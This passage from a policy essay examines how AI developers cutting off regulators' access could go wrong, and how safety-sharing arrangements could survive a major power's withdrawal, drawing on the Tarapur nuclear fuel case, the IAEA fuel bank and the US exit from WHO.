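India's Tarapur power station shows how cutting off supply can go wrong for both sides. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the station's fuel for 30 years. After the 1978 law came into force, the United States stopped, because India would not accept inspectors at all its nuclear sites. India still refused, and France took over the supply in 1982. The United States did not get the inspections it wanted, because India could buy fuel elsewhere. If a developer cuts off a regulator today, the regulator might likewise turn to a rival or to an open-weight model.

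### When owners close gates for political reasons

Critics of controlled access fear that owners will deny access for reasons unrelated to misuse. There is plenty of evidence that owners of ordinary software and AI services do this, though they usually cite a law or a security risk.

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their connections from 9 July, giving them about two weeks to find a replacement. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control, wherever they are based. Both companies had security arguments, but they applied the rules to whole groups of customers without finding that any particular customer had done wrong.

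In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court, but the report alarmed European governments that rely on American software.

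Defenders of gates can reply that a company must obey its own country's laws, and that a regulator using a safety tool is a less likely target than an oil refiner. That is probably true of most regulators, but one in a country under sanctions could lose its tools when relations with the developer's government were at their worst, even though people there would still be using AI systems.

Several safeguards could reduce the danger:

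- A safety exemption would let testing continue when other access ends. When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's commercial access to Claude in August 2025, it said that OpenAI could still use the model for benchmarking and safety evaluations.
- A notice period, perhaps six months, would apply to every closure except one based on evidence of misuse. The owner could suspend a hazardous test at once while leaving harmless ones running.
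- An appeal would go to a panel that neither the owner nor the recipient appoints alone. Nayara had a court nearby and money for lawyers, while a small regulator could hardly sue a developer in California.
- A neutral host would keep copies of the tests and filters outside the owner's control.

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is already something like a neutral host. It holds enough low-enriched uranium to run a large reactor for about three years. A member whose supply fails for political reasons can buy from the bank at market prices if the member's safeguards are in order. This is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. The bank depends on transit agreements with Russia and China, so it isn't entirely free of politics. No country has needed it yet.

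An AI version would be much cheaper, because it would store files instead of 90 tonnes of uranium. It could set conditions based on conduct, such as passing a security check, rather than on alliances. But it could not offer access to a closed model's internals unless the developer handed over the weights, which no frontier developer is likely to do.

### When a major power leaves

All these safeguards depend on governments staying in the arrangement. President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025. WHO's constitution has no procedure for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave with a year's notice. The exit took effect on 22 January 2026.

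The notice period gave WHO time to prepare for the loss of US funding but did not replace it. The United States had been its largest funder, contributing about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and other members agreed to raise their dues. The terms Congress set in 1948 required the United States to meet its financial obligations for the current year, but it left owing about $260 million, which WHO had no way to collect.

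The influenza contracts formally remain in force after the US withdrawal from WHO, because companies sign them with WHO. An American vaccine maker still owes its share of doses in a pandemic, but a government outside WHO has less reason to let them leave the country. The influenza network is in a weaker position because one of its main laboratories belongs to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In January 2025, the US government told the agency's staff to stop working with WHO. The United States can get samples through its bilateral health agreements.

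California joined WHO's outbreak response network in January 2026, although the United States had left WHO. Many leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so an arrangement for sharing safety methods should let states, cities and universities join as well as national governments.

A US exit would hurt an AI arrangement much more than it hurts WHO's virus sharing. WHO can still get viruses from nearly every other country, but most frontier AI developers outside China are in the United States. If only governments had signed, American developers' duties would end the day the United States left. Contracts signed directly with developers would last longer, unless the US government forbade the companies to carry them out. The arrangement could also collect several years of payments in advance, so that it would not run out of money to pay testers within months of an exit.

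A recipient can also withdraw from a sharing agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Safeguards under the treaty end when a country leaves it, but some older agreements keep safeguards on a particular reactor for as long as it exists. A contract for a hazardous test set could keep its security rules in force after the recipient leaves, though enforcing them would require the recipient to keep admitting inspectors.

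A regulator can prepare for either kind of exit by storing every test it is allowed to keep, saving its past results, and training its staff on at least one open-weight model. If a foreign government then orders a developer to cut off access, the regulator can no longer examine that developer's newest systems but can still test others.
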